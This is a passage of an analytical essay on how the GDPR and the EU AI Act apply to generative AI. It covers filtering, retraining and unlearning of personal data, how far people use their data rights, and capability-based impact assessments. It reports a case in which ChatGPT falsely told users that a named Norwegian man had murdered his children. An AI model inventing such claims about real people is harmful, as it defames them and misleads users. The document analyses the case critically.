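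Hamburg gives the example of a person who types their name into a company's chatbot and gets false information. Under its position, that person can still demand access, correction and, where the grounds exist, erasure, but only for what goes into the system and what comes out.

The gap is much wider for models that anyone can download. Hamburg's data protection authority considers storing a model on a company's server irrelevant to data protection law. Nolte and colleagues argue that if people can retrieve personal data from a model, then downloading, storing or sharing the model is processing, and whoever decides to do so takes on a controller's duties. Many university researchers would then have those duties.

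Hamburg and the Board also disagree about what happens if the developer broke the law in training the model. Hamburg thinks the violation doesn't affect a company that merely uses the model. The Board expects such a company to make appropriate checks before using it, such as where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the Board thinks the earlier violation should not make its later use unlawful.

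### A false accusation of murder

Chatbots also produce statements about real people that appear nowhere in the training data. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* describes a case in which ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The answer included his full name and some details that resembled his real life. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority, alleging a breach of the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

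The case moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in October 2026. After nineteen months, the man had no decision.

Jansen thinks the harder legal issue is whether an invented statement is personal data, which depends on whether it looks like fiction or fact. A murder conviction attached to a real name and real details surely looks like fact. In its 2024 opinion, the Board also accepts that personal data people get out of a model may be inaccurate, because the model inferred it statistically.

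Even if the complaint succeeds, it isn't obvious what OpenAI should correct. If no web page accused the man, there is no record to delete and no text to leave out of the next training run. OpenAI could block the accusation, or have the software look up reliable information about him before the model answers. Either fix might work for the question he asked but fail for a different one.

### Deleting the source and filtering the output

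The simplest remedy for a memorised fact is to delete the source record from the training data, which takes little work once the developer has found it. In another draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB expects developers that scrape the web to delete health data and other special categories of personal data as soon as they find them, including after a plausible request from the person concerned. But deleting the record doesn't change a model that has already been trained, and the EDPB concedes that "personal data cannot be easily deleted" from such a model.

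The Board therefore also expects these developers to filter outputs. A filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks or rewrites it if it contains protected information. Developers can add one within days without changing the model, but they have to run and update it for as long as people use the system. A filter can miss a paraphrase. If it blocks a name entirely, the system can't discuss anyone else with that name. To recognise Ilse's address, the filter also needs some record of it. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

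Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) objects that a filter hides personal data but leaves it in the weights, so it shouldn't help a developer pass the legitimate interests test. The paper also criticises the Board for borrowing a rule made for search engines. The Court of Justice gave search engines some leeway on sensitive data, and the paper argues that the Court did so because a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can check that it has gone.

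The contrast is real but smaller than they suggest. When Google removes a result, the page stays on the web and people can find it in other ways, so removal, like a filter, only makes the information harder to reach. But the person can at least repeat the search and see that the result is gone. With a chatbot, Ilse would have to try every question that might bring out her address, and she could never be sure she had finished. A filter reduces the harm to her if it stops most people from seeing the address, but it would be wrong to call that erasure.

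### Retraining

Training a new model from scratch without a record is the only one of these remedies that completely removes the record's influence. Staufer notes that it is expensive and requires access to all the remaining training data, so no developer is likely to do it for one request. A regulator can order a company to destroy a model, but individuals have to wait until the company trains its next model.

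Developers can reduce the retraining needed to delete someone's data by dividing the training data and training a separate part of the system on each portion. If Ilse's résumé is in one of 100 equal portions, deleting it means repeating about 1% of the training. Developers have to plan for this before training starts, so it doesn't help with models that already exist.

Retraining also excludes only the records the developer has listed for deletion. If the developer deletes Ilse's résumé but misses the running club's photo caption that names her, the new model may learn from the caption. It may still infer her illness from her symptoms.

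### Unlearning

Because retraining is so expensive, researchers have looked for ways to make a finished model behave as if certain data had not been in its training set, which is called unlearning. The developer prepares a forget set, with the data to remove, and a retain set, with data the model should still handle well. One common method reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make those texts less likely, and also trains the model on the retain set to protect its other abilities. Other methods edit only the weights that appear to contribute most to a particular fact.

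Unlearning takes much less computation than retraining but doesn't guarantee that the information is removed. Nolte and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-J, an older model that completed a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Trump". After they edited this fact, the model gave the new answer to the same prompt but still gave the old one to a related prompt.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) reports tests with invented authors, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a Taipei-born writer on leadership. After a basic method had removed an author's profile, new free-form questions still brought out protected information about 74% of the time. A better method, which also covered aliases and related facts, reduced this to 62%. The improvement is statistically solid, but it would hardly satisfy a person who had asked for erasure.

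*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) covers models that handle both images and text. After unlearning, testers tried several kinds of question and counted a detail as recovered if any of them worked. The averages across 15 set-ups were:

| Detail | Recovered after unlearning |
|---|---|
| Gender | 100% |
| Medication | 99% |
| Nationality | 83% |
| Date of birth | 41% |
| Address | 32% |
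| ID number | 31% |

The highest figures are less alarming because they are for details that are easy to guess. Of the 60 people in the test, 41 took no medication, so a model that always answered "none" would be right about 68% of the time. Many people also share a gender or nationality, and the model keeps learning these values from the people in the retain set. The 31% for ID numbers is more worrying, because each number belongs to one person and is much harder to guess.

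The results also depended on the direction of the question. Some models no longer gave a personal detail when asked about the person, but could still name the person when given the detail. Other models did the reverse. A developer that tests only "What is Ilse's address?" could therefore miss a leak that "Who lives at this address?" would expose.

Finally, unlearning may not last. Developers often train a finished model further, for example to suit a particular customer, and *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns that such updates can make hidden information retrievable again. "Hidden" here means only that nobody can currently get the information out of the model. It may be gone or just hard to reach, and outsiders can't easily tell which. A regulator who approved an unlearned model would therefore have to test it again after every major update.

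All these methods also need a forget set, so the developer must first find out what the model retained about a person, which is the problem Staufer describes.

### Stored chats and assistant memory

The company can delete Ilse's stored chats without changing the model's weights, because it keeps them as ordinary records linked to her account. The same is true of the assistant's memory of her, which usually consists of short notes. Once a note is deleted, the model no longer receives it.

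The practical difficulty is finding every copy of the data. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) compares the controls in several chatbots. Gemini lets users delete single prompts as well as whole conversations. ChatGPT lets them delete whole conversations and separately remove items from the memory that carries over between conversations. If Ilse deletes the chat about her numb hand, she should also check the memory for a note about it. Telling the chatbot to forget something is less reliable than using the controls, and the paper gives an example in which ChatGPT retained a fact after the user asked it to forget.

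A model may still be able to infer a fact after a user deletes every message that states it. In another example from the paper, a user who wants to remove the fact that they live in Paris deletes the two messages that reveal it, but a model can still work out the location from two later messages. Ilse has the same problem if she deletes her question about multiple sclerosis but keeps a chat about choosing a neurologist and another about working with one hand. She could delete her whole history, but she would also lose the advice about her landlord.

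A company could help by searching the remaining messages for clues and showing her any it finds before she decides. It would have to analyse her health information again, but it knows where to look, unlike the developer of a finished model.

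## Whether people can use their data rights

Nearly every remedy described so far requires the person concerned to act. Ilse has to find the setting, send the objection, or delete the chats and then check the assistant's memory. Critics argue that most people will never manage this for more than a few companies, so a law that relies on it protects them poorly.

### Solove's objection

The American law professor Solove argues in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* that these rights should be kept but can play only a small part in protecting privacy. He thinks there are too many organisations for people to deal with, people don't know enough to choose well, and one person's data affects other people.

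To control their data, people would have to use several rights against hundreds or even thousands of organisations. They would have to do this repeatedly, because organisations keep collecting data and changing how they use it. Solove gives the example of a credit report, which changes so often that someone might have to check it every day.

Suppose Ilse writes to 50 organisations and spends 20 minutes on each. That takes about 17 hours, not counting the time she spends chasing those that don't reply. The number of organisations and the time for each are guesses, and 50 is low by Solove's standards. Writing to 500 would take about 167 hours, or just over four working weeks.

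Solove cites research by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, who estimated that just reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year. *SoK* (Kwon, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 201 studies, news reports and other sources on how data rights work in practice. In experiments with a tracking app and a social network, over 90% of participants spent less than 30 seconds on the privacy policy, which is too little time to learn much from it.

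Writing only to the five companies that worry her most would take Ilse an hour and 40 minutes, but she would have to know which five matter, and Solove doubts that people can judge this. The benefits of handing over data are immediate and concrete, while the risks are vague and can change later. When the running club posted its photograph in 2016, Ilse could hardly have predicted what software could work out from it ten years later. Solove thinks even experts can't foresee such uses.

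Education can help with part of this. Kwon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a short video explained the right to avoid automated decisions. Afterward, 80% of American participants and 64% of British participants said their understanding was extremely clear. But the experiment tested only whether people could learn that the right exists, which is much easier than judging when to use it.

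The remaining problem Solove raises would exist even if Ilse had unlimited time and a law degree. Much personal data is about several people at once, such as genetic data or the letters from her sister. Data about some people can also be used to make guesses about others. Solove illustrates this with the board game Clue (Cluedo in Britain), in which players find the murderer by ruling out the other suspects. If a company has marked everyone except Colonel Mustard as innocent, it can still infer that he is guilty after deleting his record. To protect him, it would have to make the others suspects again, and they could reasonably object. Similarly, Ilse has no right to delete the strangers' chats that help a model guess her illness.

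### Do rights make things worse?

In *Privacy's Rights Trap*, Waldman (2022) goes further and argues that individual rights can do harm. They shift the work of regulation to people who mostly can't do it, and let technology companies decide what the law means in practice. They also lead the public to see privacy as each person's responsibility rather than a duty of companies. Waldman also argues that rights take the place of better laws, because a legislature that has passed a list of rights can feel it has dealt with the problem.

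The first of these claims fits the staffing agency. The agency wrote the objection form, chose its language and decided who reads it, and Marius bears the consequences. The claim about crowding out is harder to test, since nobody knows what lawmakers would have passed otherwise. Europe provides some evidence against it. The EU adopted the GDPR, with its long list of rights, in 2016, and later adopted the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and restricts others whether or not anyone objects. This doesn't refute the claim, because Waldman's essay is mainly about the United States, where individual rights were central to every privacy bill of the preceding years.

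Solove and Hartzog make the most pessimistic case in *Kafka in the Age of AI*, where they call individual control "doomed". They draw on Kafka's stories, in which people submit to authority without being forced and then blame themselves for what happens. They expect people to give up their data in a similar way. If the law requires consent, companies will tempt people to consent, and if the law gives people property in their data, people will trade it for trinkets. They also cite research by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen, who found that people often blame themselves when a company uses their data in ways they didn't expect.

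Fictional characters are weak evidence of what real people do, although Solove and Hartzog also cite psychological research. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the capabilities approach. If Ilse could easily refuse but lets a company train on her chats because she likes the product, Sen would say she has used her freedom, while Solove and Hartzog would worry that she has harmed herself by giving up control. To decide between these descriptions, we need to know whether people refuse when refusing is easy.

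### How many people use their rights

The figures below vary greatly between rights. Most come from the review by Kwon and colleagues. The last comes from a survey of 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month, reported in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

| What people did | Share who had done it | Source |
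|---|---|---|
| Opted out of retailers' marketing emails (US) | 66% | Kwon and colleagues |
| Asked for deletion at least once (Europe) | 30% | Kwon and colleagues |
| Used the right to deletion within two years of the GDPR | 15% | Kwon and colleagues |
| Moved data to another service | 7% | Kwon and colleagues |
| Used a training opt-out in chats for emotional support (US) | 14% | Kwesi and colleagues |

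The two deletion figures probably differ because they come from different surveys. The lower figure comes from researchers who had also asked people about their plans before the GDPR took effect. About 40% said then that they would definitely use the right, well over twice the share who later did.

Two thirds of American consumers in that survey had opted out of marketing emails, which is evidence against the claim that people readily give up control. They probably did so because the unwanted emails kept arriving and usually included an unsubscribe link. They could also tell whether unsubscribing had worked. Someone who opts out of AI training sees no difference afterwards, and may never have noticed the training.

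The 14% who had used a training opt-out were only about 22 people, because Kwesi and colleagues showed each participant four of nine privacy controls and roughly 157 people saw the opt-out. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 19%, and these participants came from an online survey panel, not a random sample. The researchers also excluded people who failed two or more questions about what the controls did, so ordinary users may understand the controls less well.

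Many participants found the opt-out hard to understand or doubted that it would work as promised. Being able to delete conversations made them more willing to use a chatbot than the opt-out did, although they weren't sure that deletion removed everything either. This preference makes sense because people know what deleting something is supposed to do. But it may lead them to choose the weaker remedy, since deleting a chat doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it.

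Most regular chatbot users in a British survey didn't know that companies could train models on their data, or that they could opt out. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) questioned 906 adults who used chatbots at least weekly, drawn from a sample of 3,270 chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. This is better evidence about ordinary users than most studies offer, but it dates from June and July 2024, and publicity around Meta's plans and similar disputes may have made people more aware since then.

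Awareness of the GDPR itself is also uneven. According to Kwon and colleagues, Europeans' knowledge of their rights is highest in the Netherlands, Ireland and the United Kingdom, and lowest in Bulgaria, Romania and Greece. Only about 7% of people who never use the internet had heard of the GDPR, though organisations hold data about them too.

These numbers don't show how many people wanted to use a right and couldn't. Some people who never use their rights trust the company, don't mind what it does with their data, are tired of privacy decisions, or are afraid of what they might find. People also make more effort when the data matters to them. For example, some customers of genetic testing companies follow changes to the privacy policy, download copies of their data and are prepared to delete it. To find out what stops everyone else, researchers have to ask about their circumstances.

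### Who gets left out

*Data protection as privilege* (2022), a Belgian study that uses the capabilities approach, reports nine online interviews with staff of organisations in Flanders and Brussels, including a trade union, adult education centres and groups that help older people or people in poverty. It uses conversion factors to explain why the people these organisations serve rarely use the GDPR. Personal factors include reading ability and fear. The study classes access to clear information as an environmental factor and support from others as a social one.

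The organisation for older people teaches beginners how to use a smartphone, email and WhatsApp. Its president said that students worry about where they will do their banking when the village branch closes, and that they get confused when a button moves. The organisation doesn't teach data rights because it considers them too complicated for this group. Another interviewee described people with poor literacy who leave letters and bills unopened as a way of surviving problems they can't deal with. Even a short, clear privacy notice sent by post wouldn't help them.

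People in poverty have to disclose more data to get help, and a right to refuse is of little use to them if refusing means losing that help. They often don't know which authorities share their data, and some suspect that officials use it to control and punish them. But sharing can also help them, for example when an authority grants a benefit automatically instead of asking for the same papers again. According to the interviewee, they wanted clearer information and a say in how their data is shared.

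The platform workers seem to have the most to gain. Deliveroo riders and Uber drivers want to know what data the app collects, how it makes decisions that affect their pay, and whether it discriminates against them. The right of access seems suited to this, but the union official doubted that they were interested in using it and trusted labour law more. Many workers don't know their rights or speak the country's languages, and they might lose their jobs if they complain. They also stay with a platform for only 4.3 months on average, while a company can take three months to answer a complex request.

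These obstacles add up, so removing one may not be enough. The interviews also suggest that general awareness campaigns are less useful than help from someone people already trust, at the moment they have a specific problem.

The study can identify kinds of obstacles, but nine interviews are too few to show how common they are. The researchers didn't interview any of the older people, riders or people in poverty themselves, and at least two of the staff they interviewed had no direct contact with the people their organisations serve. Staff may underestimate what people could do with a little help, or mistake politeness for lack of interest. The researchers found their first interviewees through a digital inclusion network, so organisations with no interest in the subject are missing. The study also predates ChatGPT, and some of the same people may have started using chatbots since then.

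### What happens to people who ask

Even people who know their data rights have trouble using them. Bowyer, who studies how people deal with data about themselves, sent *Response to Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2022) to the European Data Protection Board while it was drafting guidance on the right of access. The response draws on hundreds of GDPR requests that he and his colleagues had made since May 2018.

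Large companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple often answered requests by pointing people to a download tool. These tools are useful but leave out some data, especially what the company has inferred about the person or obtained from others. For AI systems, that may be the data people most want to see. Several companies took extra time just because someone had asked for all their data. Some gave people so little time to download their files that they missed the deadline, or sent the password to an old phone. A British loyalty scheme demanded photo identification although it had no photo on file to compare it with.

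Other replies arrived on time but were of little use. Slack and the dating site OkCupid supplied conversations with the other person's messages removed, though the user could read both sides in the app. Some companies sent screenshots of their internal systems. Bowyer distinguishes data that a machine can read from information that a person can understand, and says his research found demand for both. A company that sends only a huge spreadsheet provides the data but doesn't help most people understand it.

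Bowyer doesn't say how often each problem occurred, and researchers who ask for everything probably cause more difficulties than a customer with one simple question. But researchers also know how to respond when a company sends them to an incomplete tool, whereas many customers would give up. Twenty minutes per organisation therefore looks optimistic for any request that goes wrong.

A successful request can also leave people feeling less secure. Kwon and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants felt less at risk after seeing the personal information they had given a company, but more at risk when they could also see what the company had inferred from it. This reaction may be reasonable, and not a sign that the right has failed. If Ilse found "possible multiple sclerosis" in a reply from the jobs site, she would be better informed but also have more to worry about.

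### Complaints about chatbot settings

Chatbot users often complain about the controls they have. For *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) collected about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum, covering December 2022 to July 2024. They used software to pick out 30,240 posts about security or privacy, read 440 of these closely to identify the main themes, and then used a language model to sort the rest.

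About 11% of the security and privacy posts dealt with transparency and control. Users complained that training was on by default and that the guides still used the setting's old name. One user reported that a policy update had switched training back on after they had opted out. Others suspected that OpenAI was punishing them for opting out, for example by breaking the scroll bar or withholding the voice feature.

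Ali and colleagues then checked which complaints were justified. Users were right that training was on by default. They had also been right that they couldn't refuse training without losing their chat history, but OpenAI had since separated the two settings. The suspicion that OpenAI punished users for refusing appeared to be wrong, because accounts with training switched off had the same features as the others. Even so, someone who believes that refusing will break the app may decide not to refuse. OpenAI could probably correct this belief with one sentence next to the setting.

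Similar complaints continued after 2024. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Users in these posts also describe opt-outs that are hard to complete and settings that change back. In a test of this search step, about 30% of the posts the model had labelled as describing harm did not. The team includes several Google researchers.

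Forum posts can reveal problems that a survey designer wouldn't think of. They can't show how many users have each problem, because people with a complaint are more likely to post. Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. If even they struggle with the settings, other people probably struggle more. Forum posts also miss people who have never heard of the settings, and people like Ilse's sister, whose letters reached an assistant through another person's mailbox.

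Interviews let researchers test what people notice without waiting for complaints. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers in 11 scenarios and asked whether anything seemed wrong. One answer in each pair contained a manipulative or deceptive feature, which participants noticed in 83% of cases overall. The rate was lowest when an answer drew on training material without disclosing its source, which 15 of the 34 participants (44%) noticed. When the chatbot promoted particular brands, 31 noticed.

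The scenario that 44% of participants noticed concerned the undisclosed sources behind an answer, not their own data, so the figure doesn't show how many people notice when a company trains on their chats. The participants were all between 18 and 29, used chatbots regularly and had responded to a call on social media. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. They also saw two answers side by side and had a researcher asking them to look for problems, whereas Ilse sees one answer and wants to get on with her letter to the landlord. The result still fits Solove's point about expertise, because people can see an advertisement, but an ordinary answer doesn't show where the model learned it.

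### Can a few skilled users protect everyone?

Defenders of individual rights can reasonably reply to the low percentages that a right can work even if almost nobody uses it. Max Schrems was a law student in Austria when he began to challenge Facebook's use of his data. His complaints led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down two successive arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. He also founded the privacy group noyb, whose complaints helped to delay Meta's AI training in 2024. These cases affected millions of people who had not made a request or complaint themselves.

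Solove objects that someone who wins a free speech case can overturn a law for everybody, while someone who uses her privacy rights to delete her record changes only that record. This is true of an ordinary deletion request. But a person can also complain that a company's whole practice is unlawful, and a decision on that complaint can protect people who never complained. The Flanders study mentions a British organisation, Worker Info Exchange, that has used the GDPR successfully against Uber. The union official's doubts about data rights may therefore apply more to what riders can do alone than to what the law can achieve.

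The reply has limits. Schrems had legal training, time, and people who could help him. One interviewee in Flanders said of their students, "these people are not Max Schrems". The students don't all need his advantages if someone like him takes up their problems, but skilled complainants are more likely to notice a service that they and millions of others use. A campaigner in Vienna has probably never heard of the staffing agency in Rotterdam, which has a few hundred workers and a form in Dutch.

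Even a successful complaint may leave individuals to protect their own data. Meta made objecting easier after the complaints, but people who wanted their posts left out still had to object. Complaints can also be slow. The Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murder was still waiting for a decision after nineteen months, even with noyb's support. A developer can train several models in that time, and a later ruling doesn't automatically change them.

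Solove accepts that requests can have a wider benefit, because a company has to find out what data it holds before it can answer them. But this benefit depends on somebody making a request, and Kwon and colleagues mention companies that received no access requests in a whole year.

A complaint works best when a company treats everyone alike and the dispute is about the law. It is much less suited to Marius's fear that his supervisor will give him fewer shifts, because that dispute would depend on the facts of his own case. He could go to the data protection authority, but an official at Belgium's equality body told the Flanders researchers that even contacting the authority is a serious hurdle for many people.

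## Impact assessments built on capability thresholds

An impact assessment could protect Marius without him having to contact anyone, because an organisation must study a system's likely harm before using it. EU law provides for two kinds of assessment, but neither sets a level at which harm to a person becomes unacceptable. Three researchers at American universities have proposed using Nussbaum's capability thresholds to set that level.

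### Two assessments in EU law

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The duty covers private companies as well as public bodies, so the staffing agency probably needed an assessment before it trained a model on its workers' messages.

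Article 27 of the EU's AI Act adds the fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty falls on deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system in their work. It applies only to certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. According to the amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the following deployers must make one:

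- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance

Ordinary private employers are not on the list. If the city of Rotterdam used AI to assign shifts to its street cleaners based on their past behaviour, it would probably need both assessments, whereas the staffing agency would need only the GDPR assessment.

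The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, whom the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must complete the assessment before first using the system, update it when something changes, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The deployer does not have to involve anyone outside the organisation. *Recital 96*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

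No deployer has to make a fundamental rights assessment yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* (2026), while the changes to the GDPR are still proposals.

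Some systems may be exempt for much longer. The rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market by December 2027, and to later copies of that model, only once its design changes significantly. A bank that buys an old credit-scoring system in 2029 might therefore never have to assess it. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), had urged deployers to start preparing whether or not lawmakers agreed to a delay.

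The amendment also reduces the paperwork. Under the original wording, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, the newer assessment had to "complement" the one under the GDPR. Now a deployer can copy the relevant parts of the GDPR assessment or refer to them. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, must supply a questionnaire. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already set out elements for a model template. Less duplication is sensible, but a deployer that copies most of its answers may not look hard for harms that have little to do with data protection, such as unpredictable pay.

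### Adding purpose and a fixed minimum

Someone who fills in such a questionnaire still has to decide which risks are serious. *CA-CI* (Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, 2026) offers a method for this. The name stands for the capabilities approach and contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. *CA-CI* makes two changes to her theory.

The first concerns purpose, which contextual integrity traditionally treats as an optional part of the transmission principle, one of its five parameters. Roemmich and colleagues make purpose a sixth parameter, which assessors must always specify, because one AI model can be used for many different tasks.

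In one of their examples, an office assistant summarises meetings and drafts emails, using stored embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of texts. The employer later uses the same embeddings to estimate employees' skills and productivity. The data is still about the same people, and the same company holds it under the same access rules, so the five original parameters can look unchanged even though a writing aid has become a tool for judging staff. A careful user of Nissenbaum's theory would probably notice the change anyway, so the sixth parameter is most useful when assessors are rushed or would prefer to overlook it.

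The second change is a fixed minimum, so no flow may push any of Nussbaum's ten capabilities below its threshold, even if local norms allow it. Roemmich and colleagues justify this by citing Michael Walzer, a political philosopher whose work Nissenbaum drew on. Walzer held that each area of social life has its own principles for distributing goods, but warned that these areas are vulnerable to corruption and tyranny without a thin set of universal moral rules. He suggested human rights as a possible source of these rules. Roemmich and colleagues use Nussbaum's list to define the minimum.

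A capability threshold partly addresses Diamantis's worry that companies can change norms slowly until almost anything seems normal, because the threshold stays fixed when norms move. But it helps only in serious cases, since a company can still shift norms as long as everyone stays above the threshold.

### The decision rule

A practice has to pass two tests. It must suit its setting, and it must leave every capability at or above its threshold. For the second test, Roemmich and colleagues ask whether people's circumstances let them convert what they have, including their rights, into the capability:

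| Can people convert their rights into the capability? | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No, it is impossible | The practice violates dignity | Someone has a duty to intervene |
| Only with difficulty, but the obstacle can be repaired | High risk | The organisation must reduce the risk |
| Yes | Legitimate | The practice can go ahead if it also suits its setting |

Marius's right to object is a useful test of this rule, if we assume that refusing such a use is part of control over one's environment. He can't currently use the right safely because the form is in Dutch and his supervisor reads the answers. Assessors who judge the process as it is would say that conversion is impossible and the agency violates his dignity. If they instead considered what the agency could change, they would call the process high risk, because a translation and a different reader would fix it. The choice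 matters because Roemmich and colleagues use the first verdict to identify what the AI Act calls unacceptable risk, which leads to a ban, and the second to identify systems that may continue with safeguards.

The rule also doesn't cover obstacles that make conversion harder but can't be repaired. Suppose the agency has already trained its model on Marius's messages and can't remove their influence. The agency can't fully repair the damage, but conversion isn't impossible, because he can still object to future training. Elsewhere in the paper, Roemmich and colleagues instead call a practice high risk if it may harm a capability, and a violation of dignity if it will foreseeably push a capability below the threshold. That version covers cases like Marius's, if assessors know where the threshold is.

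### From a work schedule to the EU Charter

The paper's most detailed example is an automated staff-scheduling system. An employer buys it from a vendor, which built it on a general-purpose model that also handles performance reviews and promotion planning. The system rates each worker using time records, annual reviews, staff surveys, workstation logs, data about who communicates with whom, and sensors that detect bodily signs of fatigue and stress. It uses these ratings to allocate shifts.

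For the sensor data, the analysis goes like this:

1. Data flow: readings from a worker's body become part of a performance rating, and the rating now helps to decide who works when.
2. Capability: this may affect bodily integrity, so assessors ask whether workers can still make choices about their own bodies without coercion. It may also affect emotions and thought.
3. Charter right: assessors look for matching rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Roemmich and colleagues suggest freedom of thought, non-discrimination and workers' right to information and consultation.
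4. Safeguard: if workers aren't free to refuse the sensors, assessors may find an unacceptable risk. The employer can remove it by redesigning the system to work without that data.

The other flows lead to different capabilities and rights:

| Use of data | Capabilities at risk | Charter rights |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ratings start to affect shifts | Bodily health, through added stress | Integrity of the person |
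| Data about staff communications affects shifts | Affiliation | Private and family life, assembly and association, equality |
| Shifts determine pay, benefits and free time | Life, bodily health, play, control over one's environment | Freedom to choose work, health care, fair working conditions |

The method is most useful in its fourth step, where an assessor who follows each flow can tell the employer which input to remove instead of having to accept or reject the whole system. The links to Charter rights are looser. It isn't obvious why a fatigue sensor threatens freedom of thought more than privacy, and the example omits the Charter right to the protection of personal data, though Roemmich and colleagues say their list is illustrative.

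They also consider a system that alerts supervisors and the personnel department when a worker seems dangerously tired. A conventional privacy review would restrict access to the alerts and store them securely. CA-CI assessors would also ask what people with legitimate access might do with them. For example, a supervisor could treat tiredness as a lack of commitment, and the personnel department could bring it up at the next appraisal. Roemmich and colleagues therefore suggest banning the use of alerts in performance management, enforcing the ban through the software's access controls, training supervisors and auditing the results. These safeguards seem well chosen, because tired workers probably worry more about how their employer will use the alerts than about a data leak.

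The framework can also expose gaps in the law. The AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work when the system uses biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that infers emotions from the text of employees' emails may fall outside the ban, although it can give an employer similar power over them. An assessor who starts from the capabilities of affiliation and practical reason would examine both kinds of system.

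The scheduling example is an odd choice for illustrating a fundamental rights assessment, because Article 27 does not require one from ordinary private employers such as supermarkets or warehouses. These employers would be more likely to use the method in a data protection assessment, or voluntarily.

### Foodinho's delivery riders

In slides for a conference talk in June 2026, Roemmich and colleagues apply the framework to a real company. Foodinho delivers food in Italy and scored its riders with an "excellence" rating. The slides date the case to 2021 and 2024 and list three kinds of GDPR failing:

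- It gave riders vague and inaccurate information about its use of their location, their conversations and the rating.
- It did not properly explain that it profiled them, why it did so, or what the consequences were.
- It provided too little human oversight and too few chances for riders to put their side and contest decisions.

Roemmich and colleagues connect these failings with two capabilities, practical reason and control over one's environment. Riders who don't know about the rating can't consider it when deciding whether to keep the job, and those who know about it but can't contest it have little influence over their working life.

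The slides then trace how Foodinho uses a customer's rating of a delivery. The customer sends the rating so that the company can evaluate its service, which is normal in a marketplace. When Foodinho also uses it to evaluate the rider, the purpose changes and the setting becomes a labour market. The norms here are ambiguous, so the assessors turn to the dignity thresholds and look for safeguards. The slides propose notice, consent and responsible stewardship of the data, as well as ways for riders to give feedback, see their ratings and contest them.

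Consent is the weakest of these. A rider who needs the work will agree to the rating as readily as Marius would tick the agency's box. Seeing and contesting a rating would help more, but the slides had already listed the lack of such safeguards as a breach of the GDPR. The capability analysis explains well why the breaches matter to riders, but because it starts from breaches of data protection law, it doesn't show that CA-CI can find harm that the law misses.

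### Loss of control as an autonomy harm

The AI Act bans some manipulative systems only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's guidelines largely leave what counts as significant to case-by-case judgement. Roemmich and colleagues propose that harm is significant when a system will foreseeably push any capability below its threshold. They identify harms using Danielle Citron and Solove's classification, which distinguishes physical, reputational, psychological, economic, discrimination, relationship and autonomy harms.

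Loss of control over personal information is one of the autonomy harms, alongside coercion, failure to inform, manipulation, thwarted expectations and chilling effects. It means that somebody denies a person any meaningful management of data about them. The reasoning is roughly:

1. A dignified life requires agency, because people must be able to develop and use each capability for themselves.
2. Autonomy harms reduce people's agency over their goals or over the means of reaching them.
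3. So an autonomy harm can affect any of the ten capabilities.
4. It is significant if it foreseeably pushes at least one of them below the threshold.

On this account, losing control of personal data matters because of its effect on the rest of a person's life. Ilse lost control of the running club's photograph when a crawler copied it, but it would be hard to name a capability that fell below a decent minimum as a result. The staffing agency's model is more serious if it affects who gets shifts, because Marius's income then depends on a judgement he cannot see or refuse. By contrast, the German constitutional court's reasoning would give Ilse a say over the photograph as well.

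The third step is very broad. If a loss of control can affect any capability, a determined assessor can connect almost any use of data to some grave harm. The threshold in the fourth step therefore has to separate serious cases from trivial ones.

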